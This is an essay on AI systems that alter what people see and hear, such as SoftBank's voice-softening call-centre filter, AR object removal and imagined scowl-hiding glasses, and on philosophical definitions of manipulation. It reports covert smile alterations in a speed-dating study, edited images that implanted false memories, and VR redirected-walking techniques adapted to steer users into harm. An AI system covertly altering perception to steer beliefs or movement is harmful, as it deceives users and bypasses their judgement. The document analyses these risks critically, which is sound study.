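# AI systems that alter perception: consent, disclosure and the line between help and manipulation

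## How AI changes what people see and hear

Some AI systems change what a person sees or hears in real time. They run in phone lines, earphones, headsets or glasses, and alter the signal before it reaches the person. Spectacles and hearing aids have long altered sight and sound, but AI software can also recognise what a sound or an image contains. It can therefore change a single feature, such as the anger in a voice, one object on a desk or the expression on a face. Such a change can help the person or manipulate them. Philosophers dispute the exact definition of manipulation, but the word covers influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually think is wrong.

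A person's sensory input is whatever reaches their eyes or ears, directly or through a device. An alteration is any change that an AI system makes to that input. The user is the person whose sensory input changes, even if someone else bought the system, configured it or switched it on.

### SoftVoice: a calmer voice on the line

On February 2, 2026, the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank launched SoftVoice, a service that makes angry callers sound calmer to call centre workers. According to SoftBank (2026), the software analyses features of the caller's voice, such as pitch and intensity, and adjusts the tone during the call. It does not change the words. During development, the software made a woman's high-pitched voice lower and less resonant, and raised the pitch of a man's deep voice, which can frighten a listener. SoraNews24's *Japanese telecom giant to make AI filter to soften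 angry customers’ voices* (2024) describes a demonstration in which a caller bellows a question about how the company treats a customer of more than five years, and the filter converts it to an ordinary speaking voice.

Customer abuse of workers, the problem SoftBank set out to solve, is common. In a 2024 survey by UA Zensen, Japan's biggest union, 46.8 percent of about 30,000 workers in service and other sectors reported anger or intimidation from customers in the previous two years, according to the South China Morning Post. Since October 1, 2026, Japanese law has required every employer to protect staff from such treatment. SoftBank was already describing the project in June 2024, when it was called "Emotion Canceling", and said it came from an in-house programme for new business ideas. The company trained the AI on 60,000 hours of recorded voices, including shouting, according to Asia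 News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026).

In a trial of the system with about 300 people, an index of how angry the voices seemed fell by more than 30 percent on average, according to AdverTimes' *「熊殺すな！」「AI使うな!!」* (2026). Asia News Network instead reports a fall of more than 30 percent in employees' mental burden, which is a stronger claim. A voice that seems less angry probably does spare the listener some strain, but the index doesn't measure how workers feel after a week of such calls. SoftBank also found no measurable harm to call quality or call handling time.

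Fudzilla's *SoftBank develops AI to make angry customers sound calmer* (2024), which relays a report in the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, notes that SoftVoice's developers left some of the customer's anger audible. They could presumably have removed more, but they reasoned that a worker who cannot tell that a customer is angry may respond badly and make the customer angrier. An online commenter whom SoraNews24 quotes had the same trouble with an old phone that slowed voices down for elderly users. It made everyone sound sleepy, so the commenter could never tell who was angry. SoftVoice's developers therefore tried to reduce the distress that a caller's anger causes while still letting the worker know that the caller is angry.

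SoftBank does not state in its launch announcement whether the worker, a supervisor or the employer that pays for the service turns the softening on. A separate function plays warnings to abusive callers at three levels of severity, and AdverTimes reports that a manager must approve these before they play. Workers presumably know that their call centre uses SoftVoice, since SoftBank presents it as a shield for them, but they may be unsure whether the software has changed the voice on a particular call. SoftBank does not mention telling callers that the worker will hear a different tone from the one they used. Another SoraNews24 commenter raised this early on as a joke, asking whether callers would get a warning that the company would record their call and make them sound cuter.

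A SoftBank official told reporters that harassment is often hard to tell apart from legitimate complaint, so it is effective to "remove just the upsetting element", according to Asia News Network. The company then doesn't have to separate abusive callers from those with a grievance, but the software softens the voices of both. The editor who reposted Edwards's *SoftBank plans to cancel out angry customer voices using AI* (2024), a news story from Ars Technica, objected that a company can use such technology to avoid the harder and better solution of improving its products and practices. This objection concerns the employer more than the worker. If a thousand customers are furious about the same billing error, someone in the company ought to find out how furious they are. SoftVoice records calls, and keeping the original voice would partly answer the objection, but SoftBank does not specify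 whether the recordings contain the original or the softened voice.

### Five kinds of alteration

Researchers who study headsets have long placed them on a single line from wholly real to wholly virtual. In *Beyond the 1D Reality-Virtuality Continuum*, Saminathan (2026) argues for a second axis that shows whether a system adds or subtracts information. Software that draws an arrow on a corridor wall and software that deletes a lamp from a desk sit close together on the original line because both leave the user in a mostly real scene, but the arrow adds information and the deletion removes it. Saminathan based the positions on the new axis on personal experience of building and using seven kinds of system, without a study of other users, so they are best read as a proposal. For both sight and sound, it is useful to divide systems slightly more finely, by whether they amplify, filter, remove,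 add or transform what people perceive.

Amplifying something means making it stronger. A hearing aid makes sounds louder, especially at the frequencies the user hears poorly. Ordinary earphones can now do this too. Since 2024, Apple's AirPods Pro have offered a hearing-aid function for adults with mild to moderate hearing loss.

Filtering holds back one part of a signal and lets the rest through. Noise-cancelling headphones filter out the drone of an aircraft engine, and SoftVoice includes an AI noise suppressor that reduces the background sound on a call so that the worker hears the caller more clearly. Every filter depends on somebody's view of what counts as noise, and usually that view is harmless. But a worker who hears a busy hospital corridor behind a caller's voice might understand why the caller is so short-tempered, and a good noise suppressor would remove that sound.

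Removing an object from view goes further, because the system must fill the gap. Fane (2025), in *A Real-Time Diminished Reality Approach to Privacy in MR Collaboration*, built a prototype for meetings in which people share a view of a real room through headsets. A person in the room selects private objects. The software finds each object's outline using a second camera, cuts the object out and paints in a plausible background, at a resolution of 720p and more than 20 frames a second. It needs no earlier scan of the room, so the other participants see only the software's estimate of what lies behind the object. Fane criticises earlier tools, which blurred the private area or cordoned it off, as crude and visually intrusive. With a blur, though, viewers know that something is hidden, which they can't tell from a convincing image of bare desk.

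Fane's prototype also differs from spectacles, whose wearer both chooses the change and sees its effect. In the prototype, the owner of the objects chooses what to hide, and the users whose sensory input changes are the other people in the meeting.

An overlay adds something that is not in the scene. One of Saminathan's prototypes guides people out of a tall building after an earthquake. Printed codes on the walls mark the points where a person must choose a direction. The user scans a code with a phone, an algorithm computes a route, and the phone displays it. Other overlays can be much less obvious, but here the user has to hold up a phone to see the directions, so it is plain where they come from.

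To transform something is to change one of its features while leaving the thing itself visible or audible. SoftVoice's voice conversion, for example, changes a caller's tone, but the complaint can still be heard. One product can combine several kinds of alteration, as SoftVoice does when it filters the background and transforms the voice on the same call. The kinds can also overlap. A system that smooths a frown off a face could be described as removing the frown or as transforming the face.

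None of the five is wrong in itself. People amplify, filter and add to their sensory input every day, and a meeting participant who hides a bank statement from colleagues has done nothing improper. Judging an alteration requires more information, including its alteration policy, the rule that sets what the system changes and when.

### The scowl case

SoftVoice is meant to comfort its users. In an imagined example, the scowl case, the aim is to correct a false belief. A woman believes that a large share of the strangers she passes feel hostile towards her, when very few do. She wears glasses that recognise faces and redraw any stranger's scowl as a neutral expression. After some months, she comes to believe, correctly, that strangers are mostly indifferent to her.

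The case is useful even if no such glasses exist, and they would not need exotic parts. Fane's prototype already finds objects and paints over them in real time, and a prototype called ShadAR lets users write their own visual changes. A moving face at close range is harder to paint over than a lamp.

Because the two systems have different aims, they differ in whether they must change what the user believes. A call-centre worker can know that the caller is furious and still get the full benefit of SoftVoice, provided the fury is easier to listen to. SoftBank's developers wanted the worker to know, and they tried to limit false beliefs about the caller's mood, which were a side effect. The glasses in the scowl case work only if the woman's beliefs change, and that won't happen unless she more or less trusts the neutral faces she sees, rather than suspecting that each one hides a scowl. The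 glasses give her false impressions of particular faces in order to give her a true belief about strangers in general. If they hide the right share of scowls, her estimate can even match the real figure.

It also matters why the woman was wrong. People scowl because the sun is in their eyes, because they have had bad news, or because they are trying to remember whether they locked the door. If she saw these scowls accurately but read each as hostility, her mistake was in interpretation. The glasses hide the scowls without changing how she interprets them, so the first scowl she sees without the glasses may bring the old conclusion back. The glasses would also hide the scowl of the rare stranger who does mean her harm, unless the alteration policy made an exception for that face and the software could identify it.

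A bystander is a person whose face, voice or property looks or sounds different to someone else because of an alteration. The scowling strangers and SoftVoice's callers are both bystanders, but unlike the callers, who phoned the company, the strangers only walked down a street.

### Belief, evidence, testimony and autonomy

A belief is what a person takes to be true. Beliefs come in degrees, from faint suspicion to near certainty. A person's beliefs are calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 70 percent of the beliefs they hold with 70 percent confidence are true. The woman in the scowl case starts out badly calibrated about strangers and becomes well calibrated.

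Evidence is whatever bears on whether a belief is true. Much of it comes through the senses. For example, the raised voice is evidence that the caller is angry. Much of the rest is testimony, which is what people learn from being told. Nearly everything people know about distant countries or their own birth comes from testimony, and its worth depends on whether the speaker is honest and well informed. A listener can ask about that and can decline to believe. People rarely question what they see in the same way. Alterations make the distinction between testimony and the senses less clear. The directions in the earthquake prototype resemble testimony, since the user knows that an app is offering guidance and can ignore it. Someone else also chose what to show in Fane's meeting room, but the viewer sees the bare desk as if it were simply there.

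A belief is well founded when it rests on good evidence that the person has weighed sensibly, and a belief can be true without meeting that standard. Suppose a worker hears a calm voice through SoftVoice and concludes, correctly, that the caller is calm. If the software is good enough, an enraged caller might have sounded much the same, so the voice was poor evidence and the worker was lucky. A well-founded belief can also be false. A traveller who checks the timetable has a well-founded belief that the train leaves at nine, even on the morning when the operator cancels it. People want well-founded beliefs partly because they cannot rely on luck. The woman in the scowl case has gained a true belief, but whether it is well founded is much less clear, since it rests on facial expressions that nobody made.

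Autonomy is a person's capacity to run their own life by their own values and judgement. This includes forming opinions by weighing the evidence, even if sometimes badly, and being able to revise them. Altering what someone sees or hears can support that capacity. A man who puts in a hearing aid to follow an argument at dinner, for example, is better placed to make up his own mind about it. Alteration can also bypass the capacity, if somebody else decides what he ought to conclude and adjusts what he hears until he concludes it. The same device could do either, so it matters who sets the rules for what it changes and whether the user knows about them.

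### Why spectacles seem innocent

Nobody objects to spectacles, which exist to show the wearer something other than what the naked eye would see, so altering perception cannot be wrong in itself. Spectacles help the wearer tell apart things that looked the same before, such as a 3 and an 8 on a distant bus, whereas the scowl glasses make a scowl and a blank look appear identical. This loss of information may not be enough to make the scowl glasses wrong, because noise-cancelling headphones also remove information on purpose, and few people think that a passenger who dozes through a flight in them has been wronged. The passenger chose the headphones, knows what they block and can take them off. The woman in the scowl case might have chosen her glasses in the same way, but she would see the same faces if a relative, an employer or the manufacturer had chosen the setting for her.

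## What altered perception does to belief

The woman in the scowl case could have reached her true belief without glasses if a friend had told her that most strangers are indifferent to her. She could then have asked how the friend knew, or whether the friend was only being kind. When she sees a neutral face through the glasses, she has nobody to ask, and she probably walks on without noticing that she has formed a belief.

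Truth-default theory, one of the accounts of lie detection that *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) compares, holds that people believe each other unless something makes them suspicious. Even when people try to catch liars, they are right only about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So people trust both their senses and other speakers by default, but someone who doubts a claim can question the speaker.

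People who doubt their eyes usually look again, move closer or turn on a light. These checks help because each look gives some new evidence about the same thing. They don't work when an alteration runs all the time. If the woman looks again at a scowling stranger, the glasses redraw the face again. To find out more, she would have to take the glasses off, listen to the stranger's voice or ask a companion. A worker using SoftVoice is slightly better off, because the software doesn't change the caller's words and the worker can still recognize a threat from them.

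### Illusions that outlast correction

Learning that an appearance is false doesn't always make it go away. The standard example is a figure that the German psychiatrist Franz Müller-Lyer published in 1889. It has two horizontal lines of equal length. One has a pair of short fins at each end that fold back over the line, like arrowheads, and the other has fins that open outwards. To most people, the line with the outward fins looks longer.

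A viewer who measures both lines with a ruler finds that they are the same length. From then on the viewer is sure that they are equal, but one line still looks longer. The difference disappears when the viewer covers the fins and returns when the viewer uncovers them.

Some illusions do disappear. A coat on a door may look like an intruder until the light goes on. An altered face would be more like the lines, since the software draws the same neutral expression whatever the user knows. The user would also be worse off than someone looking at the lines, who knows which figure misleads and in which direction. Even if the woman knows that her glasses hide some scowls, she can't tell whether they are hiding one now. She would have to overrule, or at least doubt, what she saw in every face on a busy street, and she would probably soon give up.

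Philosophers also debate whether a person's beliefs or fears can change how things look, a possibility they call cognitive penetrability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception* surveys responses to the problem this poses for relying on experience. If the woman's fear already makes blank faces look hostile, her sight gives her poor evidence even without the glasses. In that case the glasses might not help her much, because she could see hostility in the redrawn faces too.

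### When an appearance justifies a belief

Someone who sees a ripe lemon in a supermarket can reasonably believe that a lemon is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015) uses this example to introduce a long dispute over why. On the view Pryor (2000) defends in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, if it looks to someone as though a lemon is there, that person has some justification for believing it, without first having to show that their eyes work or that they aren't dreaming.

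Pryor accepts that this justification is always defeasible, meaning that further information could remove it. A shopper might bite into the lemon and find that it is wax. Or a shop assistant might mention that the display contains wax fruit. The assistant hasn't shown that this lemon is wax, but its appearance is now a much weaker reason to think it is real.

Kriegel, in *The Limits of Experience*, replies that a feeling alone can't make a belief likely to be true. On this account, people also need justified background beliefs that such experiences are a good sign of how things are. One difficulty is that small children see perfectly well but presumably have no opinions about the reliability of sight. Some philosophers hold that a person's experience can justify a belief even if the person cannot reflect on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* notes that,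 on their view, a child who sees a bright screen may be justified in believing that it is bright.

The two sides would probably agree about the scowl case. Suppose someone else set up the glasses and the woman doesn't know that they change faces. Pryor would say she is justified in believing that a particular stranger looks neutral, and Kriegel could say the same, because a lifetime of ordinary sight has given her good grounds to trust her eyes. She has reasoned properly, even though the appearance she relied on is false. If she learns what the glasses do, both accounts imply that she loses that justification.

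Suppose that one stranger in twenty scowls and that the glasses redraw every scowl as a neutral face. She is then equally likely to see a neutral face whether or not the stranger is scowling (a likelihood ratio of one), so the chance of a scowl is still one in twenty after she looks. If she started out thinking that four strangers in ten were scowling, a hundred neutral faces would give her no reason to lower that figure. A perfectly rational user who knew how the glasses altered faces would therefore learn nothing about scowls from them. Real users may respond differently, and a few experiments have begun to measure how.

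### Smiles on a video date

In the experiment closest to the scowl case, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues secretly altered how much people appeared to smile during real speed dates (*Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, 2024). They recruited 31 single heterosexual people aged 20 to 27, 15 men and 16 women. Each participant had up to four unscripted four-minute dates by video link, 60 dates in all. Software tracked each face and reshaped the area around the mouth so the person appeared to smile slightly more or slightly less throughout the call. Participants saw the altered video of their partner and no video of themselves.

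On some dates the software increased both participants' smiles, on some it reduced both, and on the rest it increased one and reduced the other. Before each date, participants looked at a photograph of their partner and rated on seven-point scales how much they expected to want another meeting, how much they thought their partner would want one, and how good they expected the conversation to be. They answered the same questions afterwards. The researchers analysed the change in ratings, adjusting for how generously each person rated and how popular they were as a date.

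When the partner's smile was larger, participants thought the partner liked them about a third of a point more. Their own attraction to the partner was highest when the software increased both smiles. It was then more than half a standard deviation higher than on mismatched dates, conventionally a medium effect. Participants also rated conversations as better when the software changed both smiles in the same direction, even if it reduced them.

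Oddly, a participant's own altered smile made a difference even though only the partner could see it. Arias-Sarah and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which each person reacts to the face on the screen and the other responds to that reaction. They found no sign that people copied the artificial smiles, but some resonant frequencies in men's speech rose when the woman's smile was larger. Something similar could happen in the scowl case. A woman who no longer braces herself may look friendlier, and some strangers may then treat her better, so the glasses could make her new belief slightly more accurate.

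Participants did not notice the alteration. They did not reliably rate partners with enlarged smiles as smiling more than the others, although the experimenter had set the effect to be subtle but visible. The study had so few participants that a small difference in those ratings could have gone undetected. The alteration still changed what participants thought a stranger felt about them.

An ethics board at the business school INSEAD approved the experiment, and all the participants gave written consent and received payment. They agreed to take part in a speed-dating study, but they can't have given informed consent to the altered smiles, because the experiment depended on their not knowing about them. The dates were real, and participants could contact a partner afterwards.

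At the end, the researchers asked participants about sound and picture quality, then whether the video link had allowed a fair impression of each person, and finally whether they thought software had changed their partner's smile. For the last question, the researchers said they had altered only some people's conversations, chosen at random, when in fact they had altered every date. They then explained the alterations in full and told participants that anything uncomfortable on a date might have come from the software. According to the University of Glasgow's *AI facial filters have the ability to change who we find attractive* (2024), they also explained how the changes might have influenced the dates. Participants could not learn from this explanation how they would have felt about the same partner with an unaltered face.

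Every date had altered smiles, so the experiment cannot show whether two larger smiles make people like each other more than unaltered smiles would. Mismatched smiles may instead have put participants off. They were few, young and all looking for a partner, and the finding still appears to rest on this one experiment. Science News' *Smiles tweaked by AI can boost attraction, a speed-dating study shows* reports that the team plans further work, including altering gaze, age and gender and studying settings such as job interviews.

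### Alterations that people can see

An alteration can influence people who know it is there. In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) gave participants $2 to divide between themselves and a partner whose face was either clear or obviously blurred into coarse squares. In three studies of about 200 people each, participants gave less to blurred partners: 14 cents less when each participant saw only clear or only blurred photographs, 29 cents less when the two alternated, and 17 cents less after a 30-second video call with a live blur. Pooling the three studies, the researchers estimate that blurring made people about 15 percent more selfish.

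Köbis and colleagues attribute this to depersonalisation: people care less about someone who seems less like a person. If so, the blur changed how participants treated their partners without giving participants a false belief about anyone. It is less clear how far the result extends. When participants instead divided the money between their partner and the World Food Programme, blurring made no difference in the first study, increased donations in the second and reduced them in the third. They say they have no convincing explanation for the inconsistency.

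A blurred face is also very different from a neutral one. *Filtering out Empathy* (Schmidt, 2025) describes an initial study in which software that neutralised facial expressions in videos had no significant effect on viewers' empathy or donations. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary on the website of the AI vendor OwnYourAI, reports that neutralised faces modestly increased both in Schmidt's follow-up, but this second-hand account is weak evidence. For now, it would be rash to assume that the scowl glasses would make their user care less about other people.

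Navajas Fernández and colleagues tested visible changes on far more people, 2,000 across two online experiments. Participants watched six short videos of people telling a true or false story about someone they knew. Some videos were unaltered, some had smoothed skin, adjusted lighting and a virtual background, and some replaced the speaker with an animated character. Participants trusted the altered speakers less and felt less confident in their own judgments, especially when they saw a mixture of altered and unaltered speakers. But they were just as good at telling truth from lies, and no more likely to suspect the altered speakers of lying.

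Participants may therefore have learned less about honesty from faces than they supposed, since they were no worse at spotting lies when they couldn't see the speaker's real face. This offers designers of scowl glasses limited reassurance at most, because the experiments tested judgments about lying, and a scowl could still be useful evidence of anger. The participants also watched recordings and couldn't question the speakers.

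### Edited pictures and memory

What people see also affects what they later remember. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested whether AI-edited pictures can change memories of the originals. Two hundred people in the United States looked at a set of 24 photographs for two minutes, played Pac-Man for another two, and then saw a second version of the set. For the groups that saw edited material, AI had altered 12 of the 24 pictures, for example by changing a woman's expression, removing signs of melting ice or adding a military vehicle. Some groups saw the pictures as five-second AI-generated videos.

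Participants then answered questions about the originals, such as whether the bride had been smiling, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They could also say they were unsure. The researchers counted each wrong answer as a false memory.

| What the group saw second (50 people each) | Average false memories, out of 12 | Average confidence in them, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The original photographs | 2.27 | 4.54 |
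| Videos made from the originals | 2.84 | 4.38 |
| Edited photographs | 3.77 | 5.03 |
| Videos made from edited photographs | 4.64 | 5.41 |

People who saw videos of edited photographs had about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again, and were about 19 percent more confident in them. Correct answers fell from 7.9 to 5.3 out of 12, while the number of "unsure" answers hardly changed, so the edits mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones. Edits to the people in the photographs caused the most errors. Education, familiarity with AI filters and scepticism towards the media made no significant difference.

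All four groups saw the second set under a label saying that AI had enhanced the images, so the errors occurred despite a warning of sorts. Because no group saw the images without the label, we can't tell whether it prevented other errors. The memory test came straight after the second set. A participant who confused the two versions and answered from the one seen last would score the same as a participant whose original memory had changed. The experiment didn't test whether the errors lasted until the next day, or whether people would make them about a wedding they had attended.

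Words can distort memory as well. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, reports an American experiment in which a chatbot inserted small pieces of misinformation into its conversations with users, who then had more false memories and fewer correct ones. Whether people see something or are told it may therefore matter less to their memory than to how they assess the claim when they first encounter it.

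Creating a memory of an entire event that never happened is a much bigger step than altering details of a real one. In the 1995 "lost in the mall" experiment, about a quarter of participants came to report a false childhood memory of being lost in a shopping centre, and a later replication found 35 percent. *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, in Scientific American, draws on a re-examination of data from a replication and concludes that such memories are harder to create than these figures suggest. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' participants misremembered details of scenes they had really seen, an effect that is perhaps easier to produce.

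### Attributing the signal to the world

People in these experiments saw altered images for minutes at a time, in a laboratory or through a website, whereas the woman in the scowl case wears her glasses for months. The effect on her could grow as she stops thinking about the glasses, or shrink as she learns how they change what she sees. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, gives a reason to expect that people will often forget about the device, though the chapter contains no new experiment.

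The argument depends on distal attribution, the brain's tendency to assign a signal to the outside world instead of to the device or body part that delivers it. In Rosenberg's example, a hiker puts a walking stick down in mud. The hiker's hand feels only the stick, but the hiker perceives soft ground ahead, rather than a soft stick, and adjusts the next step. In the same way, a person wearing good enough glasses would see a neutral stranger rather than a neutral picture on a lens.

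Distal attribution can go wrong even when a person knows better. When Rosenberg sits in a parked car at a car wash and the rollers move past the windows, the car seems to move. The eyes detect motion, the sense of balance doesn't, and long experience of driving biases perception towards the wrong interpretation. The Müller-Lyer illusion similarly persists in people who know the lines are the same length.

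Rosenberg argues that whether a scene seems real depends much more on consistency than on picture quality. A nearly dark room seems completely real even though a person can barely see the furniture, but it would stop seeming real at once if the person's leg passed through the table. In the early 1990s, work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory on a system that mixed real and virtual objects showed that a delay of only 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could spoil the effect. Rosenberg contends that consumer headsets such as Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 are now consistent enough, and that AI will help by adapting virtual objects to whatever is happening around the user.

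Rosenberg worries mainly about additions, such as a virtual passer-by, visible only through one person's glasses, whose sports shirt advertises a nearby bar. Users may be less likely to notice subtle changes to real things. A virtual passer-by needs a shadow, footsteps and a convincing way of avoiding people, all of which a real stranger with a redrawn mouth already has. The user could still notice an inconsistency if, for instance, the neutral-looking stranger started shouting. Hiding an object is riskier for the designer, because somebody may reach for the apparently empty patch of desk and touch it.

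Virtual reality offers more evidence that people respond to scenes they know to be unreal. *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (Tseng, Khamis and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which headset users took a longer route around a virtual pit instead of walking across it, although they presumably knew the real floor was solid.

Designers also use changes too small for users to notice. In redirected walking, the software slowly rotates the virtual scene as the user walks. The user corrects course without realising it, so a path that seems straight can curve around a small room. This usually benefits the user, who can explore a large virtual world without hitting a wall. Tseng and colleagues adapted two published techniques of this kind into applications that could lead users to hurt themselves, to show how others could misuse them. They didn't measure how often such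 an attack would succeed, and their wider account of the risks comes from two workshops with eight researchers and designers. But they point out that even when the use is harmless, a user may agree to redirected walking in advance and still be unable to tell, at any given step, whether the software is steering them or what it is steering them towards.

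## What makes an influence manipulative

Redirected walking steers people without their noticing, yet few users would complain that the software manipulated them. Everyday manipulation can be much easier to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to do something and has failed to convince her with reasons. Without forcing her, he could exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so she relies on his. Most people would call at least some of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to find anything they all share, because nagging isn't secret and exaggeration needn't put pressure on anyone.

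Philosophers have proposed several definitions and mostly test them against examples like these. Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia entry and revised it in March 2026, has himself defended two of the definitions. Altered perception provides harder examples. In one, a call centre switches on SoftVoice and tells its workers. By contrast, researchers in the speed-dating experiment secretly enlarged or reduced people's smiles, and in a version of the scowl case, the woman's brother sets up the glasses and never tells her what they do to faces.

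### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. The person isn't aware of how it works, and couldn't easily become aware of it even if they tried to find out what was affecting their decision. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects this definition but explains its appeal. The definition separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both open. A robber wants the victim to know about the gun. It also fits a common worry about online services, which learn a lot about their users and influence them in ways the users rarely see.

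The smile changes closely fit this description of manipulation, because participants had no unaltered video to compare with what they saw. SoftVoice doesn't fit, because workers know about it and can allow for it even when they are unsure about a particular call.

The scowl glasses are a less clear case than they seem. The woman doesn't know what the glasses do, but if she began to wonder why everybody looked so calm, she could lift them for a moment on a busy street and watch a few faces change. This check is easy, though it would probably never occur to her. If being able to discover an influence "easily" includes having some reason to suspect it, her brother's influence is hidden.

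The usual objection is that some manipulation happens in plain view. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She cancels the trip out of guilt, though she may be fully aware of what he is doing. In another of Klenk's examples, a marketing expert called Zaire sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows how the targeting works and who profits from it, and she tries to ignore the advertisements, but she still begins to question her assumption that she won't have children. One could reply that the advertisements merely prompted her to think about the matter, but it is harder to deny that the father manipulates his daughter.

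Klenk also objects to what the definition implies about people who see through an attempt. By that definition, a salesman who plays on a car buyer's pride hasn't manipulated him if the buyer notices, so whether it counts as manipulation depends on how alert the buyer is. This objection seems weaker. A liar whom nobody believes has still tried to deceive, and a defender could say that the salesman has likewise tried to manipulate. That reply doesn't address the case of the father, who wasn't trying to hide anything.

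Some philosophers therefore look for secrecy in the influencer's intentions rather than in the method. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone can be manipulative while hiding neither.

### Interference with reasoning

Another approach starts from the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, as people once feared subliminal advertising would. If bypassing reason means switching it off, almost nothing counts as manipulation, and none of Irving's tactics do. If it means any influence that isn't a rational argument, far too much counts. Someone who dresses well for a first date gives little evidence of how they normally look, and a frightening picture of a smoker's lungs may add nothing to what the viewer already knew, but neither is obviously manipulative. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) suggests a middle course, in which manipulation fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective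 and deliberative choice. People will disagree about what counts as respect, and so about how this definition distinguishes dressing up for a date from subliminal advertising.

More recent definitions accept that the target is reasoning and focus on how the influence affects that reasoning. Gorin (2018) defines manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. According to Renzo (2025), a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, so that the person either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

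These definitions explain why manipulators often need a target who can think. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago plants Desdemona's handkerchief where it will arouse suspicion and leaves her husband, Othello, to conclude that she is unfaithful. The alteration in the speed-dating study also relied on the participants' reasoning, because they sensibly inferred that someone who smiles at you a lot probably likes you. But the researchers chose the size of the smiles without regard to what the partner felt, so the influence didn't track the participants' reasons. Renzo's definition is slightly harder to apply, because the researchers wanted a measurement and presumably didn't care whether anyone pursued an unsuitable partner. Still, they intended participants to respond to smiles that nobody had made, and would have learned nothing if they hadn't responded.

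SoftVoice probably falls outside both definitions as long as some of the anger remains audible. It soothes the worker whether or not the caller has a real grievance, but the worker can still hear the complaint and decide whether to apologise or fetch a manager.

A company that can't avoid small distortions in how its headset shows faces is still responsible for the distortions it chooses. Headset makers might object that they have to display faces somehow, so it is unfair to call any particular way manipulative. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle influences meant to help people choose better, argue similarly. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and patients are more likely to accept an operation when told that 90 percent of patients survive than when told that 10 percent die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds to this argument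 with the example of a man on a crowded train, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers but isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

### Tricks, pressure and mistakes

Noggle's 1996 definition relies on ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief falls short of its ideal if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. A person's attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short in one of these ways. This covers more than lying. Iago gives Othello both a false belief and an unjustified rage, and a guilt trip can work without any false statements.

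The ideals are the influencer's, so someone who sincerely passes on a mistake isn't manipulating anyone. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard. Barnhill (2014) adds that the person influenced must fall short of the ideals in a way that is typically, or in the circumstances probably, against their interests.

By Noggle's definition, the researchers manipulated the speed daters by leading them to think a partner liked them more or less than the partner's real smile suggested. Barnhill's condition probably holds too, since misjudging a date can lead someone to dismiss a person they would have liked. SoftVoice could be a problem only if workers ought to feel distressed when a customer shouts at them, but few people think they should, and the employer clearly does not.

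The main objection to this approach is that some manipulators don't use tricks. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a man who cooks horribly and tells his wife that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat lunch. She can give in without having any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Klenk also describes a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. Some readers will find the politician insincere rather than manipulative, but the husband's case is still a problem for this approach.

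Faden, Beauchamp and King (1986) place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. They give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but takes the drug because refusing would be awkward. This kind of pressure explains why nagging and emotional blackmail are manipulative, but it doesn't explain Iago's manipulation of Othello, because Iago puts no pressure on him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

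None of the three alterations puts pressure on its user. SoftVoice even weakens the kind of pressure these philosophers describe, such as when a customer shouts at a worker until the worker waives a fee.

A definition can simply join the two ideas with an "or". Rudinow (1978) did roughly this, defining manipulation as deception or playing on a person's supposed weakness. But that doesn't explain why people use the same word for such different things. Noggle (2025) tries to explain it by proposing that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. A trick induces a faulty mental state. Pressure induces akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement, as when a parent buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. But pressure may not always work this way. A parent might reasonably decide that a quiet week is worth the price of the phone, in which case the nagging has worked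 without inducing a mistake. In the three alterations, which involve no pressure, the new account leads to the same conclusions as the old one.

### Carelessness about reasons

By Klenk's own definition, someone manipulates a person if they aim to get that person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and don't care whether the method reveals any reasons there may be for it. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) compares this indifference to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true, unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false.

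This covers the father's open guilt trip and also people who mean well. In one of Klenk's examples, a school cafeteria manager puts the healthy food where students are most likely to take it. The manager may care a great deal that the students have good reasons to eat it, but picks the spot because it works, and the placement doesn't show them those reasons. The brother in the scowl case is in the same position. He presumably knows some of the good reasons to think that strangers are mostly indifferent, but his glasses would show the same neutral faces if every stranger in the city hated her.

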